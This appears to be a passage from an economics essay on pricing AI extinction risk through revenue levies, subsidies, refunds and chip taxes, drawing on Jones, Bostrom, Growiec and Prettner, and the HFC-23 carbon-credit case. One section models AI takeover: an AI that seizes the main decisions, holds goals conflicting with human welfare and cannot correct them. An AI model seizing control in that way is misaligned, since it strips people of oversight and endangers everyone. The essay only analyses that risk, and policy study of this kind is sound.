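### Charges tied to revenue

Making the charge a share of revenue would keep it payable. Tax offices already assess and audit revenue, and Faivre and Cen point out that in the United States a tax bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, while other regulation often needs a supermajority. A 10 percent levy would raise $5 billion a year from OpenAI.

That amount equals the charge for a 1 in 17 million chance of extinction, however much risk the company adds. Charging for expected harm up to a ceiling of, say, 10 percent of revenue would work properly for the safest developers. But developers above the ceiling, who account for most of the expected harm, would pay nothing more for adding further risk.

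A levy of this kind has the advantage of giving companies less reason to move abroad than a charge that would close them. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may move computing to wherever taxes are lowest. A company facing a 10 percent levy may stay, but one facing closure has a strong reason to leave, and its models would endanger just as many people if it ran them from another country.

### Whether an unpayable charge discredits the method

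Many people will see a charge larger than a developer's revenue as a sign that something has gone wrong. Governments charge for harm instead of forbidding it so that worthwhile activities can continue, which they can't do if nobody can pay the charge. The thresholds are also strict. The same kind of calculation would have required RHIC to close at any risk above about 1 in 2.6 billion a year, and few new technologies come with evidence that their risk is that low. If the charge always leads to closure, a government doesn't need to calculate it and could just decide whether it believes the danger is real.

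The charge would not always force a developer to close, though. A developer that adds a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction would owe $830 million, less than 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue. And a polluter's inability to pay is not evidence that its pollution is harmless. If a sixth kiln earned $10 and did $500 of damage to the neighbours' health, its low earnings would not show that the damage had been overestimated.

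A developer's ability to pay the charge can also change for reasons unrelated to danger. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), so its break-even increment for that year was 1 in 18 million. At its latest pace, its revenue would cover the charge on fifteen times as much risk, but the growth in sales did not make its models correspondingly safer.

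The better view is that a charge the developer cannot pay is still correct if its inputs are correct. The developer's ability to pay is not one of those inputs, so anyone who finds the result absurd has to dispute the probability of extinction, the value of a life or the number of people counted. The most serious objection is that revenue leaves out much of what users gain, so a model might be worth having even if its developer could never pay the charge.

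## Benefits that revenue leaves out

Suppose a model brings in $70 billion a year, gives people another $200 billion a year of benefits they don't pay for, and adds one chance in a million of extinction for each year of use. Leaving aside running costs, a charge of $83 billion would exceed the model's revenue, so the developer would withdraw it. The world would avoid $83 billion of expected harm but lose $270 billion of benefits, leaving it $187 billion worse off.

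At a risk of ten in a million, the charge is $830 billion, which is more than all the benefits, so the developer is right to withdraw. Withdrawing is a mistake only if the risk is between 0.8 in a million, above which the charge exceeds revenue, and 3.3 in a million, above which it exceeds all the benefits. So a charge above revenue does not prove that the activity should stop. How often such a charge makes developers withdraw by mistake depends on how much of the benefit they fail to collect.

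### Customers and outsiders

Some of the $200 billion is consumer surplus, the amount users would have been willing to pay above the price. The rest goes to people who bought nothing, such as patients who benefit when other laboratories build on a discovery. Economists call this second part an external benefit, the counterpart of an external cost.

Consumer surplus does not justify a lower charge for risk. The expected harm from a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is $83 billion, however much users value the product. If each use adds to the danger, the developer can add the charge to the price of each use, and only people who value a use more than the harm it causes will keep paying for it. The charge is harder to pass on when the release itself creates the danger, because the developer then has to recover a fixed sum from its sales. Similarly, a bridge may be worth building even though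 no toll would pay for it, because a toll high enough to cover the cost would keep most drivers away.

A government can solve this by paying the developer a fixed sum and leaving the rate unchanged. With a grant of $20 billion, the developer in the example makes a $7 billion profit and keeps the model running. It still saves $8.3 billion for each one-in-ten-million reduction in extinction risk, so it will spend $5 billion on a precaution that reduces the risk by that much. If the government halved the rate instead, the developer would also keep the model running, but it wouldn't buy the precaution, which would save it only $4.15 billion.

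An external benefit justifies a subsidy in proportion to its size. If a model leads to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives, and neither the developer nor anyone else can charge for it, the benefit is $100 billion at $10 million a life. That outweighs a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which amounts to 8,300 expected deaths. The government can also wait until the treatment exists to pay the subsidy, whereas it has to collect the charge for extinction risk beforehand. Waiting is a considerable advantage because every developer will promise cures.

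### What innovators keep

William Nordhaus, who devised the asteroid example, also estimated how much of an innovation's value goes to the innovator. His estimate for American business outside farming since the Second World War was 2.2 percent, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). He put the innovator's share at 7 percent in the first year and assumed that these profits shrink by 20 percent a year as patents expire and rivals copy the innovation. An invention worth $100 a year would therefore bring its inventor $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $35 in total, while other people would keep benefiting from it.

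Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on capital, so dividing a developer's revenue by 2.2 percent does not give its benefit to society. His figure is also an average. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large share of the gains, while weather forecasters keep almost nothing. Some evidence suggested that computer and internet companies kept less than older industries because rivals could copy them quickly. Investors in the late 1990s apparently missed this. The sector's market value rose by about $6 trillion, which made sense if the companies kept 90 percent of the gains, but Nordhaus's estimates supported a rise of only $400 billion.

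### What users would want for giving up AI

Consumer surplus can also be measured by asking users. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) argued in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* that consumer surplus tracks well-being more directly than GDP does, especially for digital goods. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked roughly 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused each offer traces out a demand curve without anyone having to name a price.

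The average user wanted $124.50 a month, which gives

115.3 million users × $124.50 × 12 = $172 billion a year

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the consumer surplus from generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. This figure is already net of subscriptions, because anyone who gives up AI also stops paying for it. All the growth since March came from new users, and the value per user fell slightly. An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024, when the main developers' American revenue from generative AI was about $7 billion.

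Users' valuations vary widely. Half of the users would have given up AI for a month for $11.48, while 12 percent of respondents turned down even the largest offer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap valuations at $500, which they regard as cautious, but the average depends heavily on that cap. On a curve that matches their mean and median, a $1,000 cap would raise the average to about $200, and with no cap it would be infinite. Developers can't simply collect this surplus. On the same curve, they would have to charge roughly $285 a month on top of present prices to raise $83 billion a year from American users with one flat fee, and about four in five users would leave. This estimate is optimistic because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

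These answers are also hypothetical, and they probably overstate what the world would lose if one developer closed. The question was about losing every AI tool at once, but someone who loses only ChatGPT can switch to Gemini or Claude, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no significant difference in value between users of different tools. A developer's contribution to consumer surplus, like its contribution to risk, is only what would be missing without it. The respondents also imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student might want $200 to do without AI if her classmates still had it, but much less if they all lost it.

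### Set against the danger

At the uniform rate, $183 billion covers 2.2 chances in a million. Other countries' users gain too. If AI is worth as much to them relative to income as it is to Americans, the surplus grows in the ratio of world output to American output:

$183 billion × 123.6 ÷ 31.8 = $711 billion

Since this estimate scales benefits to income, the value of lives should be scaled to income too, which puts a one-in-a-million chance of extinction at about $14 billion. The world's surplus then covers a risk of about 51 in a million a year. The lowest published forecast, the superforecasters' median from 2022, averages 49 in a million a year for all developers together, so on that forecast the gains from today's AI roughly match the danger. At 1 percent over ten years, the danger is twenty times as large as the surplus could cover, and only AI that made people much richer or longer-lived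 could make up the difference.

### How much risk growth can justify

Jones studies such an AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Each year that people run it, consumption grows by a share g, and humanity dies out with probability δ. Another year is worth the risk as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, which is 6 for the average American. With growth of 10 percent, a yearly risk of 1 percent costs 6 percent and is worth taking at first, while a risk of 2 percent costs 12 percent and is not.

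At a risk of 1 percent, people should stop once growing richer has raised v to 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, the μ of the Ramsey rule. At a risk aversion of 1, which gives the logarithmic formula, v rises so slowly that consumption grows 55-fold before v reaches 10, so using that formula means accepting a one in three chance of extinction. At 2, which gives the simplest formula, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 after consumption rises 57 percent. At 3, consumption has to rise only 27 percent, and the total risk is 2 percent.

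Population size does not affect this condition, because everyone bears the risk and benefits from the growth. The same applies to later generations, so a regulator who includes their lives in the extinction loss should also count the benefits AI would bring them if humanity survived.

For small risks, the condition gives the usual price. To accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, a person needs a permanent rise in consumption of six parts in a million. For the average American, that is 24 cents a year, or about $10 over 40 years. For 8.3 billion people, 24 cents each comes to $2 billion a year. A discovery that permanently added $2 billion a year to the world's consumption would thus make up for a single one-in-a-million risk, so it is misleading to compare the charge for a one-time risk with only one year of a lasting benefit.

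In the fuller model Jones uses, all of AI's risk comes at the moment people adopt it. The table gives the model's highest acceptable risk for additional cases.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and life expectancy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the last column is high almost entirely because of the extra years. After discounting for impatience, a life expectancy of 100 years counts as 50 years in this model, and one of 200 counts as 67. Someone who gained the extra years but no money would accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent. When Jones gives the distant future more weight by lowering the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption, at a risk aversion of 2, falls from 7.1 to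 3.1 percent. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would enjoy the longer lives.

The value of every benefit short of longer life therefore depends on risk aversion, which the evidence does not settle. At a risk aversion of 2, V should rise by about 2.2 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Viscusi and Masterman found an increase of only slightly more than 1 percent across countries, which fits logarithmic utility much better. But differences between today's rich and poor countries are weak evidence of how people would value being 55 times as rich as Americans. Logarithmic utility also implies that people would accept almost any danger for unlimited wealth, which seems a good reason to distrust it at such high incomes.

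### The same danger with different benefits

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the growth rate and the risk are separate inputs. Growiec and Prettner derive both from the same chain of events in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions with probability p₂, and its goals conflict with human welfare with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it cannot correct them when they later go wrong. The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

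p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner think that explosive growth also requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The probability of lasting abundance, meaning explosive growth without a disaster, is p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄), where p₁ is the probability that AI arrives, p₂ the probability that it then takes over, and p₃ and p₄ the probabilities of going wrong at each later step. If all four are 50 percent, the chance of disaster is 19 percent and the chance of abundance is 6 percent. If AI is certain to arrive, has an 80 percent chance of taking over and has a 10 percent chance of going wrong at each later step, the chance of disaster is 15 percent and the chance of abundance is 65 percent. The charge would be nearly the same in both cases, although the benefits are about ten times as likely in the second.

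With a risk aversion above 1, they find that a planner who cannot remove the danger may prefer not to develop such an AI. Later extinction is less bad in their model because people enjoy the growth first and the planner discounts the future. A planner who didn't discount would not accept certain extinction at any date in exchange for growth.

### Surgery for a fatal disease

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches far higher acceptable risks by looking only at the lifespans of people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has some 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, rather than never,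 would then lengthen the average life if the risk of extinction x satisfied

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x < 97 percent.

Much of this limit comes from giving a year in the thirteenth century of a life the same weight as a year in the next decade. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year and constant death rates, the limit falls to 44 percent. Without discounting, it would be 33 percent if medicine added only 20 years to the average life. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, though in the simple model the gamble is worth as much as declining it.

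The model also leaves out anything people want besides their own years of life, such as grandchildren or the survival of humanity. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that an overall judgement would have to include factors he does not cover. A regulator should therefore not allow the 97 percent risk. But the argument shows that a person-affecting view, which gives later generations no value, can favour more risk as well as a lower charge, because people now alive could gain so much from a cure for ageing.

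### Other routes to the same benefits

A benefit counts in a model's favour only if people would not get it without the model. If a safer system would find the same cure five years later, the riskier model's benefit is having the cure five years sooner. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research can still lower the risk.

Suppose that releasing the model from the opening example carries a one-time extinction risk of five in a million, and that another year of safety work would reduce this to one in a million. Waiting forgoes $270 billion of benefits but avoids $332 billion of expected harm, so the developer should wait. If the work reduced the risk too little, or the benefits were large enough, the developer should release the model now.

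Bostrom does the same calculation in lives. At the death rate he assumes, a year's delay gives each person a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch. If the launch carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least about 2 percentage points. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. In many of his cases, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before launching it.

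That plan depends on whether companies would pause once they had a finished product, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It also depends on people's health during the pause. If medicine cut age-related decline by nine-tenths without superintelligence, a 50-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay does now. Some of the gains from AI may also be possible without a dangerous system. Growiec and Prettner expect moderately faster growth from transformative AI that never takes over, which carries no risk of extinction in their scheme. A developer of a dangerous model who cites cures for cancer as a benefit should have to show that narrower systems could not find them.

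### Who gains and who runs the risk

These calculations all add one person's gain to another's loss. By the consumer surplus study's figures, 44 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 did not use generative AI. They gained no consumer surplus from it but faced the same extinction risk as users. Most people outside the United States have even less connection to the companies creating that risk.

The extinction risk people would accept for themselves also depends on how long they have left to live and how much they consume. With a discount rate of 3 percent, Bostrom's comparison gives a limit of 87 percent for someone with five years to live and 34 percent for someone with 60. Poverty also raises the limit in Jones's model, because poor people gain more well-being from each dollar. At a risk aversion of 2, the yearly risk below which a person should start using the AI is 4 percent on half the average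 American consumption, 1.7 percent on the average and 0.8 percent on twice the average. These limits assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, and a poor person whom the growth never reaches has no reason to accept any of the risk.

The decision-makers may not resemble any of these people. Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers, they think, suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. A charge at least makes the decision-makers weigh other people's lives at the value those people place on them.

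Compensating the people at risk would give them more of the gains. In the opening example, everyone alive would need about $10 each, and the total benefits would be three times that cost. But the developer receives only $70 billion of those benefits, which is less than the full cost, so users or taxpayers would have to pay the rest.

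## Paying developers to reduce the risk

A government could also pay developers to make their models safer. If adding a one-in-a-million chance of extinction does $83 billion of expected harm, removing that chance is worth $83 billion. *Environmental Economics* (Cropper and Oates, 1992) gives the standard example from air pollution. A subsidy of 10 cents for each pound of sulphur a plant stops emitting gives the same incentive as a tax of 10 cents on each pound it emits, because either way emitting another pound leaves the plant 10 cents worse off.

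Suppose a developer's model adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, and precautions costing $4 billion would cut that to 0.6 in a million. The precautions save the developer $33.2 billion under a charge and earn it the same amount under a subsidy at the same rate, so it buys them in both cases.

In symbols, let r be the rate and B the baseline, which is the probability the model would have added without the subsidy. The developer receives

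r × (B − Δp) = rB − rΔp

The last term is the ordinary charge, so a subsidy is that charge combined with a gift of rB, which is $83 billion here. The gift doesn't change what the next precaution is worth to the developer, but it affects who stays in business.

### Safer models, but more of them

A charge lowers profits and drives some firms out of the industry, while a subsidy raises profits and draws others in. According to Kohn's *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates were the first to see that a subsidy can therefore cut each firm's emissions and still raise the industry's total.

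The same can happen with extinction risk. Suppose four developers could each build the model in the example. Before any precautions or payments, A would earn $60 billion a year and B $20 billion, while C would lose $10 billion and D $25 billion. The total risk is the sum of the developers' risks, and the number of rivals doesn't affect earnings.

| Policy | Who operates | Chances in a million added | Earnings minus precautions and expected harm | Government receives |
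|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | 2 | −$86 billion | 0 |
| Charge | A | 0.6 | +$6 billion | $50 billion |
| Subsidy | A, B, C, D | 2.4 | −$170 billion | −$133 billion |

With the subsidy, each model is 40 percent safer, but the total risk is a fifth higher than with no policy. The government pays C and D $33.2 billion each for making their models less dangerous, so they run models that would otherwise lose money.

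Total risk doesn't have to rise. If the precautions cut each model's risk to 0.4 chances in a million, four models would add 1.6, fewer than the original two (though the larger payments might attract a fifth developer). Kohn also describes simulations by Stuart Mestelman in which new firms bid up the cost of scarce managers, which limits entry enough for total emissions to fall. Shortages of chips and researchers might have the same effect in AI. But B would still be running a model that does more harm than good, and the charge would have stopped it from doing so.

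### Paying for a plan nobody can check

A subsidy also requires the regulator to know B, the extinction risk from the model the developer would have built without the subsidy. This adds to the difficult comparison a charge already requires, between the world with the model and the world without it. If a developer planning a model with a one-in-a-million risk persuades the regulator that it had been planning one with a two-in-a-million risk, it collects $83 billion without changing its plans. It could also make the claim true by leaving out containment until the regulator pays for it.

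Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Taxes versus subsidies*, compare polluters who ask for subsidies to clean up to a robber who wants his victims to finance his going straight. They accept that some polluters have a fair case, such as a firm that built its factory far from any town and was surrounded by houses decades later. AI developers cannot make this argument, because the people they put at risk were there first.

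### The gas that was worth more than the product

The best-documented case of a manipulated baseline comes from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, rich countries could meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in poorer countries. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Some of the largest projects were at factories that made the refrigerant HCFC-22 and produced HFC-23 as a waste gas. The rules counted each tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

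Wara (2008), in *The CDM*, works out what this meant for a typical plant, where each kilogram of refrigerant comes with 0.03 kilograms of waste gas:

0.03 kg × 11,700 = 351 kg of carbon dioxide, or 0.351 credits

0.351 × €10 = €3.51

Destroying the waste gas cost about €0.09, and the refrigerant sold for about €1.60. A factory could earn more than twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product.

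The mechanism's board saw the danger, so it admitted only existing plants and capped the waste a plant could claim at 3 percent of refrigerant output. DuPont had cut its waste to 1.3 percent at an American plant and wanted that figure to be the limit. The 19 plants that joined reported an average of 2.99 percent. Their output also grew by 50 percent during the years that set their baselines, compared with the 33 percent analysts had forecast. Wara can't tell whether the plants were responding to demand or to the credits.

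Later evidence suggests that the credits led plants to produce more waste gas. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) studied Russian plants under a related scheme. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste gas at those plants increased dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013.

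The buyers paid far more than it cost to destroy the gas. The 19 plants were expected to earn about 82 million credits a year, worth €820 million at €10 each. Wara estimates that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost $31 million a year. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that the plants had received 540 million credits by July 2015, and that HFC-23 projects accounted for a third of all the credits the mechanism had issued.

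It is less clear that total emissions rose. Munnings and colleagues examined 12 projects in China and Mexico and found that the plants had also destroyed a lot of gas without receiving credits for it, partly because the rules set some baselines conservatively. These uncredited reductions nearly cancelled out the credited reductions that weren't real. The case is therefore good evidence that firms respond to a baseline and that a subsidy can cost many times what the reduction costs, but weaker evidence that such a subsidy must increase total pollution.

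Schneider's remedy is to give plants credits only for beating a strict benchmark. A regulator could likewise pay AI developers only for reducing risk below that of the safest comparable model. But nobody can measure a model's Δp the way an inspector can measure the gas leaving a factory. Subsidies from abroad might also make a government slow to regulate its AI developers. China took 65 percent of its factories' credit revenue in tax instead of requiring them to destroy the gas.

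### Research that makes every model safer

Most of these problems apply to paying a developer for the safety of its own model. Research that any developer can use is different, because much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it, including the developer's rivals.

Suppose five developers each add one in a million to the risk of extinction, and a new way of testing models would cut each one's contribution by a tenth. The research costs $20 billion. Under the charge, each developer would save $8.3 billion, so none would do the research alone, although together they would save $41.5 billion. A developer that could license the method might recover its costs, but rivals could copy it for free if it were published, and keeping it secret would limit the benefit to the developer's own models. A $12 billion grant would leave a single developer with $8 billion to pay, slightly less than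 it would save. Without a charge, no developer would save anything, and the government would have to pay for nearly all of the research.

Cropper and Oates make a similar point about people who protect themselves from pollution. If one person's precautions also shield the neighbours, that person will do too little unless somebody else contributes.

A research grant depends much less on a baseline, because the government pays for work it can inspect. The government still has to judge whether the developer would have done the work anyway, and entry by new developers remains a problem. *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax* (Fullerton and Mohr 2002) describes a subsidy that makes each unit of output cleaner but also cheaper to produce, so output may grow enough to raise total pollution. Safety research could have the same effect if it makes models more reliable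 and therefore easier to sell, which is a reason to keep the charge while funding the research.

### What a reduction might cost

Whether such research is worth paying for depends on how much risk it removes for the money. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* estimates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points costs between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. The estimate is meant to help with decisions about AI, but it is based on the risks from asteroids and climate change, for which cost figures exist.

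AI Impacts assumes that spending $250 million a year would halve a one-in-100-million yearly risk of extinction from asteroids. Over the 86 years from 2015 to 2100, that would reduce the total risk by 0.000043 percentage points. At the same rate, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would cost $58.1 billion a year.

For climate change, AI Impacts starts from an estimate that the chance of "infinite impact", something close to extinction, is 0.01 percent. It then uses a calculation by Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman that limiting greenhouse gases to 500 parts per million instead of 700 cuts the chance of at least 6°C of warming from 11 to 1.2 percent. If the chance of infinite impact falls in the same proportion, it drops by 0.0088 percentage points. Cutting emissions that far would cost $1.2 trillion to $3.1 trillion a year. Geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to cool it,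 would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and AI Impacts assumes it would reduce the risk by the same amount.

These are yearly costs for a single reduction spread over the whole period, so comparing them with the charge rate requires multiplying by 86. Since 0.01 points is 100 chances in a million, the result then has to be divided by 100:

| Measure | Yearly cost of removing 0.01 points | Total cost per chance in a million |
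|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1.1–11.4 billion | $0.9–9.8 billion |
| Asteroid defence | $58.1 billion | $50 billion |
| Cutting emissions | $1.3–3.5 trillion | $1.1–3 trillion |

If reducing extinction risk by one in a million is worth $83 billion, geoengineering and asteroid defence are worth their cost on that basis alone, but cutting emissions is not. Cutting emissions may still be worthwhile, because nearly all its benefit comes from preventing ordinary climate damage, which the table leaves out.

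Both ends of AI Impacts' range are based on remedies for climate change and assume the same reduction in risk. The top is more than 3,000 times the bottom because geoengineering is so much cheaper than the other remedy. It looks cheap partly because the estimate leaves out the dangers it would create. Nobody knows whether AI risk has a cheap technical remedy. AI Impacts expects the first money spent on a neglected problem to achieve the most, which would make AI safety cheaper than these figures suggest. An agreement not to race might save money, as nuclear disarmament does.

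Jones assumes a cost instead of estimating one, and the assumption fits badly with his main result. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000 to each of them. The spending is optimal in his model apparently because the calculation includes the benefit of ten years of safety work but only one year of lost consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption were included, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and Americans protecting only themselves would do best to spend nothing.

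Under the same assumption, spending on safety looks much better when people in every country are counted. If spending a year of American GDP lowers the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points, each one-in-a-million reduction costs about $13 billion, well below the $83 billion it is worth to the whole world. The case for spending that much therefore depends on counting foreigners, or on safety being cheaper than Jones assumes.

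### Paying less than the full rate

No government could pay the full rate for a large reduction. Removing 0.01 points would cost $8.3 trillion, about a quarter of American output. If the government can't pay, the danger remains, whereas a developer that can't afford a charge withdraws its model.

But a government only has to pay developers slightly more than their precautions cost, even if the reduction in risk is worth far more. Suppose three precautions each reduce the risk of extinction by ten in a million, and cost $0.5 billion, $4 billion and $50 billion per one-in-a-million reduction. If the government pays the full value of the reduction, developers adopt all three and collect $2.5 trillion, although the precautions cost them only $545 billion. If it pays $5 billion per one-in-a-million reduction, they adopt the two cheaper ones and collect $100 billion, so the government gets two-thirds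 of the reduction for 4 percent of the money.

Removing the remaining ten chances in a million is still worthwhile, since it would cost $500 billion and prevent $830 billion of expected harm. Developers would do it under a full charge but not under a partial subsidy. A government that counted only its own citizens might stop even earlier, because at the American rate of $3.4 billion per chance in a million, only the cheapest precaution is worth buying.

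### Combining charges and subsidies

Fullerton and Mohr show that a subsidy combined with a suitable tax on output can have the same effect as a Pigouvian tax. For AI, the government could assume that every model of a certain size adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and charge its developer $83 billion. It would then give refunds at the same rate for any risk the developer proves it has removed. A developer that cuts its risk to 0.6 in a million would get back $33.2 billion and pay a net $49.8 billion, the same as the Pigouvian tax on the remaining risk.

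This arrangement largely solves the baseline problem, because exaggerating the original danger would raise a developer's bill as much as its refund. The arrangement also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Cropper and Oates see the same advantage in deposits that polluters recover only by showing they did no damage. Developers would still overstate how much risk they had removed, so a regulator would have to check their claims.

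Under another combination, which Cropper and Oates credit to Gene Mumy, the government pays existing firms for reducing risk below a baseline and charges them for any risk above it. New firms have a baseline of zero, so they pay for all the risk they add. An existing firm keeps its right to payment even if it closes. In the example with four developers, C and D would stay out, B would accept $83 billion a year to withdraw its model, and A would continue with precautions. The risk would be 0.6 in a million, the same as under the charge. But the government would pay out $116 billion a year instead of collecting $50 billion, and developers who expected the scheme would rush to release models before it began.

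Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. Fullerton and Wolverton (1997) support the general idea in *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument*, where they argue that a tax and a subsidy can differ in size and apply to different goods. Governments can count chips more easily than they can estimate the probability of extinction, and a modest tax on chips would bring in steadier revenue than the full charge on extinction risk.

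Suppose the tax raised $15 billion a year for research on reducing the risk. At $83 billion per one-in-a-million chance of extinction, a year's research would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by at least one in 5.5 million. Research that reduced risk as cheaply as asteroid defence does in AI Impacts' estimate would meet that threshold, but research as expensive as cutting emissions, per unit of risk removed, would not.

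Like the flat levy on kilns, a chip tax gives a developer no reason to be careful. Cropper and Oates accept a tax on a related input as second best where nobody can monitor the pollution itself, which is roughly the case for AI risk today. A chip tax could fund research into measuring the risk, and the government could move to charging for the risk itself as the measurements improved.
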